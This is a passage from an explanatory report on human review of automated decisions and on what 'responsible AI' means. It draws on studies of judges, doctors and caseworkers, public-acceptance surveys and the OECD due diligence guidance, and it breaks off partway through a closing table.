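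A caseworker's ability to refuse an unfair order matters most to the argument about oversight. An agency that automates the whole process loses that protection unless its software is built to reject such orders too.

### Courts

Laboratory participants have little experience with a system and little to lose, whereas judges have used risk scores for years to decide real defendants' cases. The best evidence comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of one large American city, where nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that between October 2016 and March 2020 the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

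The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that they would not mistake leniency for poor prediction. Released defendants missed court or were arrested again at a rate 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm.

The tenth of judges who succeeded seem to have used information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail. The others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

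Elsewhere, scores have had little effect on decisions. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a ready-made score classified defendants less accurately than judges did, also tested whether seeing the score changed decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in preliminary data that it made little difference overall. *Man and machine* concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

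When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt claim, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should check that the creditor has met the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps reviewers do this by citing the relevant documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%. Unlike a risk score, a citation gives the reviewer something definite to check.

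### Hospitals

A system that doctors have come to trust can easily mislead them. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so these figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead doctors.

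In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, the problem was instead that doctors failed to draw on a language model's useful knowledge. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That model is also old by now, but later results in *AutoAnalysis* show the same general pattern.

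More recent studies suggest that the size of the problem depends on how doctors use the system. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. So the advice did slightly more harm than good at that threshold, but the experts usually kept to their first judgement.

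*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real hospital care, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The doctors' notes looked much the same with or without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

### Benefit offices and child protection

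The strongest field result in favour of combining people and algorithms comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some workers saw an algorithm's risk score when they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children fell too. Because the trial compared workers with and without the score, it shows that the algorithm improved workers' decisions, but not that workers made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

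Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of workers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A caseworker who does the same might closely examine a file scored 95% and give little thought to Marta's 70%.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in employment offices predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, to help them direct support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed what they did in response, but not in the intended way. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a better outcome for a chatbot that helps caseworkers guide people through public benefits. It made the caseworkers' answers more accurate, particularly among newer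 staff.

Most of these field studies test whether AI helps a person decide, and far fewer test whether a person catches the AI's mistakes, which is the relevant question for laws on human oversight. The good results mostly come from systems that gave staff information for a job they were already doing. Those systems are closer to the flag version of Marta's agency than to the approval version, in which the caseworker receives a finished proposal.

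### What reviewers need

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that a human reviewer needs time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest a machine's output. Experiments support some of these conditions better than others.

Reviewers probably need adequate time to correct automated decisions, but time alone isn't enough. Lack of time clearly damages human decisions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a "benefits roulette" in overloaded American agencies, where the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. It is less clear that extra time makes people better at resisting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave up right answers about equally often with and without time pressure, though their errors were larger when they had to hurry. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*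 simulates how workload can weaken review in a welfare office, but language models played the reviewers, so it is weak evidence about people.

Of the things that might help reviewers correct automated decisions, independent information has the best evidence behind it. The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have known relevant things it didn't, and people who were good at classifying birds improved on the AI's answers. The information has to be relevant, because most judges also had extra information and used it badly. An explanation of the software's output is a poor substitute, since it comes from the system under review. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that they help people catch errors. Green considers it more promising to have people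 record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Marta's caseworker, for example, could read her pay slips before looking at the score.

Reviewers need the power to override automated decisions, but formal power alone changes little. Judges with full power to override mostly used it badly, while the recruiters and lenders with that power put their employer's interests first. Incentives can also make it safer to agree with the algorithm. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges became 30% to 40% more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases, apparently because they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election more often followed advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little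 change in misconduct. A caseworker who has to justify overriding a recommendation but never accepting one will feel a similar pressure.

Feedback is the condition with the least evidence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for it because they couldn't tell whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. But experience alone may not teach people much. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers would learn even more slowly if they heard about a mistake only when a family appealed months later. The planted files that a regulator could use to test reviewers would also let caseworkers find out the same day whether they were right. If the agency mixed in files it knew had been decided correctly, it would also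 learn how many good decisions caseworkers overturn, and could then work out whether they improve decisions overall.

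## Which decisions people are willing to leave to AI

Even if Marta's agency knows how many mistakes its software makes and how many of them its caseworkers catch, it still has to choose which decisions to automate. It could ask the public. If most people agreed on which decisions to leave to machines, a framework could adopt their answer without settling the philosophers' disagreements. Surveys and experiments suggest that people largely agree about extreme cases and much less about those in between.

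### An early survey of 100 tasks

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that four factors explain how much of a task people want to delegate to AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. They listed 100 tasks, from jury service to reading a child a bedtime story, and collected about 1,000 responses from Americans online. Each respondent rated one task and chose one of four arrangements, scored from 1 to 4: the person works alone, the person leads and AI helps, AI leads and the person helps, or AI does everything. Half the responses were about doing the task oneself, and half were about asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it.

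Respondents most often wanted a person to lead and AI to help. On average, they didn't favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks. Scheduling an important business meeting scored 3.0, diagnosing flu 2.4, judging whether a defendant will reoffend 1.8, and explaining treatment options to a cancer patient 1.4.

Trust predicted these preferences best. The correlation between the degree of automation people wanted and their confidence in the AI's ability was 0.52 for tasks they imagined doing themselves and 0.59 for tasks they imagined giving to someone else (1 would be a perfect match). This result is close to circular, since anyone who thinks AI can do a job reliably will be readier to let it. More surprisingly, Lubars and Tan found no statistically significant link between risk and preferences after correcting for the number of tests, although Canada's directive and the EU AI Act both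 require more human involvement as the possible harm grows. Respondents were more influenced by whether a task needed social skills or creativity.

Respondents also agreed little with one another. Their agreement was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.17 for the others, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. House cleaning and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks. The averages for single tasks are rough because each version of the survey had only about five responses per task, but the survey offers little evidence that people agree on which tasks to leave to AI.

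### Hiring, grading and work schedules

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer pattern. The study surveyed 589 Americans who matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. It also covered 100 uses of AI, half by individuals and half by organisations. Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked which of five qualities applied to each, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. About 70 people rated each use.

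| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Grading students without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 44% | 33% | 25% | 67% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
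| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Creating work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 83% | 5% | 15% | 37% |

The five qualities predict the average ratings well. For 40 uses by organisations, leaving out those about how to treat AI itself, the best-fitting formula was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*,

where the letters stand for the shares of people who ticked risky, benefits someone, dishonest, unnatural and reduces accountability. For hiring, that gives 5.92 − 1.05 + 0.47 − 0.61 − 1.34 − 0.67 = 2.72, almost exactly the actual rating. Across the whole list, the researchers predicted each use's average from the other 99 uses and accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so people were doing more than weighing costs against benefits.

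Some of this fit may arise because people decide whether they accept a use first, then tick the boxes that support their decision. To check, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial. But the formula predicts average ratings, and individual ratings vary a great deal around those averages. Differences between the uses explained only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

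People find some uses of AI acceptable even when no person is involved. Handling customer service requests "without human involvement" scored 5.12, well above hiring or grading without review. People seem to object when a machine alone decides something important about someone.

People could judge the software at Marta's agency very differently depending on how the agency described it. They rated fraud detection among the most acceptable uses on the list, but rated determining eligibility for benefits below neutral. Software that looks for hidden income and then stops payments arguably does both. The largest difference between the two uses was in accountability, with 60% of people thinking AI would reduce it in benefit decisions and 21% thinking so for fraud detection.

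### Life, death and success rates

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of driving, parole, medical and military decisions. In most of them, participants read about either a person or a computer making a decision and rated how permissible it was for that person or computer to make it, from 1 to 5. A parole committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80. People still preferred a human decision maker when the decision turned out well. In one story, a risky operation saved a child from paralysis. The doctor who chose to operate scored 3.43, and a computer that made the same choice scored 2.71.

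Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion partly to people's belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Their statistical analyses fit that explanation, but an experiment gave it only mixed support. When they gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with slightly more feeling but did not find its decisions significantly more permissible.

Limiting the computer to advice and giving it a higher success rate than the doctor both had more effect. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's operation, 4 picked the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. In another study, participants chose between the doctor and the computer after seeing their success rates. When both rates were 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's 75%, 72% chose the computer.

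That reversal depended on participants choosing directly between the two. Other participants rated only one decision maker, after reading that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. For them, it made no significant difference whether the computer succeeded 75% or 95% of the time. An agency could therefore report strong or weak support for the same software depending on whether its survey offered a comparison.

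Later research suggests that aversion to AI is real but varies with the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on how 76,142 people respond to AI as consumers. They found a small average aversion, about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals, and describe it as changing fast. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. For example, they tend to prefer AI for sales forecasts but often want a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even when AI is more accurate.

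People's reactions to moral judgements also depend on who or what they think made them. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants preferred language models' assessments of moral scenarios but agreed less with judgements they believed a machine had made. Myers and Everett found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) that people distrust advisers who reason by adding up benefits and harms, and expect AI advisers to reason that way.

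### Choosing for oneself

Some people would welcome AI involvement even in their most personal decisions. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Relatives often have to speak for patients and, according to Sim and colleagues, misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

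The researchers built a prototype proxy on the language model GPT-4o and asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train it. Participants entered what mattered to them, such as independence, and how much pain and expense they would bear to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. In each, they said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart before seeing the AI's recommendation and the reasons for it.

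Participants said the AI's recommendation matched what they would want in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But it matched the choice they had already made in only 56 cases, or 75%. In the nine cases that make up the difference, they had chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the AI's reasons. The AI may have helped them understand their own wishes, or it may have talked them into a different choice. One participant said it supplied "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged people more. If a proxy can change the wishes it is supposed to represent, the person's agreement afterwards is weak evidence that it represents those wishes faithfully.

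In group discussions about AI in end-of-life care, some participants wanted the system to help them work out their values or start a difficult conversation with their parents. Others wanted it to defend their wishes when they no longer could. One man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but that in the panic of her final hours he had told the doctor the wrong thing. A woman said she would trust the AI over a doctor, because she believed a doctor would have to attempt resuscitation. Several participants insisted that a person must approve the final decision, and one thought the decision was too painful for a machine to make at all.

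Another woman wanted resuscitation in most of the scenarios, even though she thought it rarely worked, so that her children would know they had tried. A proxy that considered only her medical prospects would have missed this reason.

The answers of fifteen volunteers facing imaginary illnesses show that some people would delegate a decision that depends entirely on personal values, though they can't show what most people would accept. Philosophers who reserve such choices for the person concerned might reply that these participants had already chosen and only wanted someone to carry out their wishes. Participants could also decide whether to appoint the proxy and what to tell it, while Marta can do neither with her agency's software.

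### From acceptance to justification

What people accept today may differ from what they would accept if they knew more. Bigman and Gray's comparison of success rates suggests that good evidence can persuade people to accept AI decisions. Deliberative polls test this more fully by letting people learn about an issue and discuss it before they answer. Eriksson and colleagues cite a poll by Arnesen and colleagues on AI in the public sector, in which people viewed AI more favourably for welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than for parole.

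Better information could also make people less accepting of AI. The most popular arrangement in these studies is a person who decides with AI's help, but respondents may not know how often human reviewers miss the software's errors. Lubars and Tan, for instance, did not tell their respondents how well people or machines performed.

Even well-informed acceptance wouldn't show that a decision is justified. Most people who answer a survey will never have a benefit stopped by mistake, so a majority can approve of a risk that falls on a minority. Their reasons may also be poor. In the formula for organisations, "unnatural" accounts for more of the gap between hiring and work schedules than any other quality, but being unnatural is a weak objection, since it applies to pacemakers too. Participants rated using AI to predict and prevent crimes at exactly 4, higher than using it for benefits, although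 EU law forbids some crime prediction. Such predictions may be unreliable or unfair even if people tolerate them.

People may also come to accept a use of AI through experience with it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use generally thought it more acceptable. Perhaps people try what they already approve of. But if familiarity increases approval, an agency could automate a decision first and cite public support later, and that support would be no evidence that the agency had been entitled to automate it.

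A democratic government still has to take public opinion seriously, because it exercises power on the public's behalf. Citizens may reject a procedure that makes fewer mistakes, just as they may reject an efficient tax. A September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that most Americans want more control over the use of AI. Officials have an interest in claiming that better-informed people would agree with them, so they should test that claim by informing people and asking again.

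Objections can also point to faults that an agency can fix. If people fear that nobody will answer for a wrongly stopped benefit, the agency can name an official who will. Polling claimants doesn't settle whether Marta could reasonably endorse a rule, but the agency is likely to misjudge this if it never hears their objections.

Marta's agency could bring together a representative group of taxpayers and a group of claimants. Both groups would compare the results of all three versions, including how often caseworkers catch planted mistakes, and question people whose payments the agency had wrongly stopped. The agency should publish the two groups' answers separately, because there are far more taxpayers than claimants. If both groups accept automatic letters but reject automatic suspensions, the agency would need a very strong reason to go ahead with suspensions. If taxpayers accept automatic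 suspensions and claimants don't, the agency can't treat the majority's approval as Marta's consent.

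## What researchers, companies and standards bodies mean by responsible AI

Suppose the taxpayers and claimants who advise Marta's agency accept automatic suspensions on condition that the agency uses only responsible AI. The agency and its software supplier both promise this, but each party may mean something different by the term. The claimants may expect an official to answer for mistakes, while the supplier may mean that its software passed a test for bias. The agency's managers may be thinking of a completed risk assessment, and its lawyers of a law that permits the suspensions. All of them could find support in published definitions.

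### From research policy to company principles

The term comes partly from European research policy. Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsible AI*, connect it to "responsible research and innovation", which gained prominence with Horizon 2020, a research programme the European Commission launched in 2014. Under this approach, researchers work with the rest of society throughout a project so that the results fit what people need and value. They try to anticipate effects, question their own assumptions, include the people affected and change course in response. They therefore have to consider early whether society wants the product at all.

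Companies later wrote principles for AI products. Microsoft's six are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Some of the terms resemble ones used in research policy but have different meanings. In responsible research and innovation, inclusion means that affected people take part in the discussion. Microsoft's principle of inclusiveness says that "AI systems should empower everyone and engage all people", which describes the finished product, and a product can work equally well for people of every background even if nobody asked them whether they wanted it.

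### How researchers define the term

In 2025, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues published a review of earlier reviews. They searched four databases for systematic reviews of AI and responsibility, found 555 papers, and kept 12 after screening. Five of the 12 never explain what they mean by responsible AI and are written as if readers already know.

The reviews also use "responsible" and "responsibility" in five senses. In some, the words mean accountability when something goes wrong. In others, they mean an organisation's commitment to society, a set of practices for developing AI, or careful use by the people who operate it. In a few, they mean the motives that lead people to follow the recommended principles, such as professional duty. The twelve reviews show that researchers don't share one definition, but the sample is small and five of the reviews concern education or health care, so the exact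 proportions mean little.

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, found that only 5 of the 254 papers they analysed set out terms for defining responsible AI. That figure overstates how often researchers leave the term undefined. They searched for papers on AI and privacy that also covered ethics, trust or explanation, and didn't require them to mention responsibility, so many had no reason to define responsible AI.

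They then proposed their own definition, in which responsible AI is human-centred and earns users' trust by making decisions ethically. This includes being fair, accountable and unbiased, having good intentions, and following society's laws and norms. Responsible AI also explains automated decisions to users and protects their privacy through secure software. The definition may emphasise privacy partly because the search selected papers that mentioned it. A bigger problem is that the definition refers to trust, explanations and privacy only for users, and the user of the agency's software is Marta's caseworker, not Marta. One study that Göllner and colleagues reviewed found that members of the public are not users of AI but are "subject to AI". To protect Marta, the definition would have to mention people in her position.

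The computer scientist Virginia Dignum gives a broader account, treating AI as a combination of technology and the people who develop and work with it. On this account, responsibility takes more than completing an ethics checklist or adding features to a program. *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adopts this view and adds that AI should be able to "reason about and act according to human values", and that developers should be aware of its effects on society and accountable for them. It therefore gives responsibilities to both software and people, but does not settle what happens if the software's reasoning about values differs from people's.

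*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI system as one that "ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use", in line with its specifications and the rules of the field it is used in. An auditor first checks whether the system meets those requirements. Accountability then means establishing who is liable for decisions that follow from its output.

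This definition is easier to apply than one that mentions good intentions, because a regulator can ask for the audit and the name of the liable party. But an auditor can only compare a system with requirements that somebody else wrote. If benefits law let the agency stop payments over any mismatch, software that did so could pass the audit. The same program might also count as responsible in one country and not in another.

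### Four meanings in public definitions

These definitions, along with those of companies and public bodies, combine four meanings:

- a quality of the system, such as safety or fairness;
- a process in an organisation, such as assessing risks before a product's release;
- the answerability of particular people for what the system does;
- use of the system for permitted purposes.

Four of the five senses in the umbrella review fit this list. The fifth, motives, explains why people act responsibly rather than what they have to do.

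Business definitions mostly describe a process. Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of ‘responsible AI’* quotes a definition that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used in a 2022 survey of 1,093 people at large organisations. BCG's *What is Responsible AI?* now gives a different one. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* presents the term as an aim for the company's designers.

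Public bodies often write about trustworthy AI or risk management instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* aligns the company's work with these functions. The EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI have seven requirements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also has principles for trustworthy AI. Its 2026 guidance for companies refers to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore that has separate sections on safety, security and robustness.

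| Source | Wording | Main meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, on its aim | "prioritize people in our design process" | Process |
| Microsoft, on accountability | "People should be accountable for AI systems" | Answerability |
| MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG in 2022, quoted by Stackpole | "a framework with principles, policies, tools, and processes" | Process |
| BCG today | "the process of developing and operating artificial intelligence systems" | Process |
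| NIST's functions, listed by Microsoft | "Govern, Map, Measure, and Manage" | Process |
| OECD, on trustworthy AI | "AI systems that embody the OECD's AI Principles" | Quality |
| Two of the EU's requirements, listed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | "human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety" | Quality, with some process |
| Singapore's AI Verify, cited by the OECD | "Safety", "Security", "Robustness" | Quality |

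Microsoft combines several meanings of responsible AI. Most of its principles concern how AI systems should behave, while the principle of accountability concerns people. The company also has an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and a central process for checking before release that staff have addressed the risks. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has reorganised the rulebook around the parts of a product, including models, platform services and applications. This reflects the difficulty of assigning responsibility when a customer builds an application on a model that another company trained. If the application misreads Marta's wages, someone has to work out which part failed before anyone can answer for it.

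The two business definitions differ in whose interests they mention. Under the 2022 version, companies develop and run AI "in the service of good for individuals and society" while still transforming their business. Under BCG's current version, they align AI with "organizational purpose and ethical values", again with a large effect on the business. A debt collector's software could fit the company's purpose and still ruin the people who owe money. Only the ethical values would protect those people, and BCG offers to help each client articulate its own principles.

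That flexibility is convenient for companies, but it makes their promises hard to compare. In the 2022 survey, 36% of respondents said confusion over the term was an obstacle. Two years later, MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* reported that 72% of a panel of experts disagreed that international standards were similar enough for global companies to apply responsible AI effectively. One panellist, the law professor Simon Chesterman, feared organisations would "simply pick the standards they like". Others thought countries already agreed on enough basic principles for companies to stop making excuses. Both views can be right, because companies can agree that AI should be fair and still measure fairness in incompatible ways.

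### Responsible and trustworthy AI

Many writers treat "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" as synonyms, and those who separate them disagree about how they are related. Göllner and colleagues think trust should result from responsible AI, so trustworthiness covers only part of responsibility. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat trustworthy AI as the broader idea, covering law, ethics and technical matters such as robustness. They use "responsible AI" to emphasise ethical and legal use, including audits and liability, though they also list accountability as a requirement for trustworthy AI. A Microsoft blog for developers describes trustworthy AI more narrowly, as reliable, robust and secure systems.

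It helps to distinguish how reliable software is from how responsibly people use it. A shop that uses accurate, secure face-recognition software to turn away customers who wrote bad reviews is using reliable software irresponsibly. A hospital with an unreliable system can still act responsibly by warning its staff about the faults and keeping the system away from patients until engineers fix the faults.

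The EU's guidelines don't follow this division, because their requirements for trustworthy AI include human oversight and accountability. An agency that calls its software trustworthy in the EU's sense is therefore making a claim about its staff as well as about the software's robustness and security.

### The OECD's guidance for companies

In February 2026 the OECD published its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. The guidance never defines "responsible AI". Its first chapter has a section called "Introduction to responsible AI", which describes the benefits of responsible AI and what it depends on, but the chapter defines only trustworthy AI. The OECD glossary has no entry for responsible AI either.

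The guidance does, however, set out a detailed process. Due diligence is a company's continuing effort to find, prevent and repair the harm connected with its business. The OECD divides it into six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
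5. Tell people what the company has done about the harm.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, when appropriate.

These steps apply to companies that develop AI, companies that supply AI developers with data, money or computing power, and companies that use AI. At every step, companies should involve the people the system may affect and hear from them before making major decisions.

The OECD calls its idea of risk "outward-facing", meaning risk to people, society and the environment. If the company that makes the agency's software buys insurance against lawsuits, its own financial risk falls, but Marta is just as likely to lose her flat, so the outward-facing risk hasn't changed. NIST's framework, by contrast, lists transferring a risk as one possible response to it. It also counts good consequences, not just bad ones, following an international standard for risk management. The OECD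 and NIST differ in emphasis, since NIST also has organisations map a system's effects on individuals and society. The EU AI Act likewise concerns harm to the public, but the OECD's idea of risk also covers harm by a company's suppliers and customers.

A company's duties depend on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and repair the damage. If it contributes to harm by others, it should end its contribution, repair its share and press those others to change. If it is only linked to the harm through a business partner, it should use its influence on that partner.

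In one of the OECD's invented cases, a company sells a warehouse operator software that monitors workers' messages and moods. The operator, which has a reported record of unlawful union busting, uses the software to find and dismiss workers who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because it designed a product likely to cause such harm, built in too few safeguards and sold the product to a customer with that record. In a variation, an academic institution gets the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff. Here the seller has not contributed, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect misuse. By the same reasoning, a company that sold software for automatic suspensions to Marta's agency, knowing that the software misread two months' pay as one, would probably have contributed to her loss.

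Because companies can't address every harm at once, the OECD has them start with the most significant, based on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it and how likely it is. Its examples include AI that determines the length of criminal sentences and biased recommendations that cancel financial aid for thousands of families. The OECD treats both as reasons to act early but doesn't rule out either use in principle. It calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", though it also wants companies to halt a system when severe harm is occurring or imminent.

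OECD Watch, a civil-society network that lobbied for stronger text, welcomed the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. But it complained that the OECD didn't list the wide range of harms from AI with detailed examples, didn't single out governments as users and possible misusers of AI, and didn't explain where other standards fall short on consultation and remedies.

The OECD deliberately left out a fixed list of harms so that the guidance would stay current, though it gives scattered examples. That is reasonable for a general framework, but it lets a company that wants to do little decide for itself which harms matter. The complaint about governments is stronger, because the OECD wrote the guidance for companies, although it advises developers to consider whether a customer is, for instance, a court or an intelligence agency. The agency that stops Marta's money is a public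 body, so most of the guidance applies to its supplier and not to the agency itself.

Although the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are voluntary, anyone may complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them. The office offers mediation and must publish a statement at the end. Marta could bring such a complaint if the software's maker were a multinational, but the process would be unlikely to end before her rent was due.

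### Where people who build AI agents place responsibility

Official definitions matter less if the people who make the products reason differently. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each spent about half an hour on three hypothetical dilemmas that became harder as the interview went on.

In one dilemma, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers gives some of them more jobs than others, and its customers then start using the schedules to decide on bonuses and promotions. The agent later turns out to favour men, younger workers and people without children, because it gives priority to workers who accept overtime and irregular hours. The other two dilemmas involve a sales agent that uses pushy but legal tactics and a purchasing agent that chooses cleaner suppliers without the customer's knowledge.

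Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh values such as fairness, privacy and safety, which appear in most company principles. Most participants rarely did. Their reasoning fell into three patterns, which place responsibility in different hands:

| Approach | Who is responsible | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-centred | Mainly the customer, who decides how to use a lawful tool | "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" |
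| Design-centred | The provider, for building in safeguards, and the customer, for human review | "it needs to be a human being that makes the final decision" |
| Ethics-centred | The provider, even beyond what the law and customers demand | "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong" |

The comparison with OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, works for a tool that leaves every choice to its user. It is weaker for an agent that picks its own sales tactics, because the customer may not know what the agent is doing. The OECD's case of the warehouse operator also weakens the comparison, since a seller can share responsibility for a customer's foreseeable misuse.

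Most participants kept to one main approach across the dilemmas. Two colleagues could therefore both support responsible AI but disagree about whether the scheduling agent is their responsibility. A customer-centred colleague might offer the employer a setting to adjust, while an ethics-centred one would refuse to supply an agent that disadvantages parents.

The study is too small to show how common each approach is, and Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that sorting the answers involved subjective judgement. For example, they quote one engineering manager to illustrate the design-centred approach but elsewhere describe the same person as consistently customer-focused. They also told participants to assume that everyone involved had given informed consent. That assumption makes it easier to leave responsibility with the customer, and it doesn't hold for people like Marta, who never agreed to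 the software.

### Does the label settle what a machine may decide?

If responsible AI is a quality of the system, a good enough machine could be allowed to make almost any decision. People who think decisions should go to whoever, or whatever, makes them better can accept this, since better software would be given more authority. Some qualities do set limits. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues think a responsible system should recognise cases unlike those in its training data, then warn the user or decline to make a prediction. If Marta's employer had adopted an unfamiliar payroll format, such a system might have passed her file to a caseworker. But this limit depends on what the software can handle, so the system would pass on fewer cases as it improved.

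An organisation that follows a process-based definition must still decide for itself what AI should do. Two agencies could follow the OECD's six steps, consult claimants and publish their reasons, yet one might automate suspensions while the other refused. The process is still useful because it can uncover harm that managers had overlooked. It could even lead them to drop the project, in the spirit of responsible research and innovation, but only if dropping it is a real option from the start.

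Requiring answerability rules out AI decisions for which nobody can fairly take responsibility. This excludes fewer decisions than it seems to, because under the theory of meaningful human control, an official can answer for automatic decisions without approving each one. Someone who thinks Marta is owed a human decision will not be satisfied with having a person to blame afterwards.

Defining responsible AI as permitted use gives the most direct answer, because a rule can name the decisions that a machine may or may not make. California's law on health insurers, for example, reserves judgements of medical necessity for licensed professionals. But this definition defers to whoever wrote the rule. Legislators, software companies and customers may disagree about which decisions to allow, and the US military has changed its definition of responsible AI. The umbrella review found that writers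 who recommend "using AI responsibly" often don't explain what that involves, which leaves users without a rule to follow.

### One system, four verdicts

The four meanings can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose Marta's agency wants to run the automatic version, and the facts are as follows:

| Meaning | What the agency has done | Is automatic suspension responsible? |
|---|---|---|
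| Quality of the system | In secure, careful tests, 10 of 1,000 suspensions were wrong, and no group fared worse than another | Yes |
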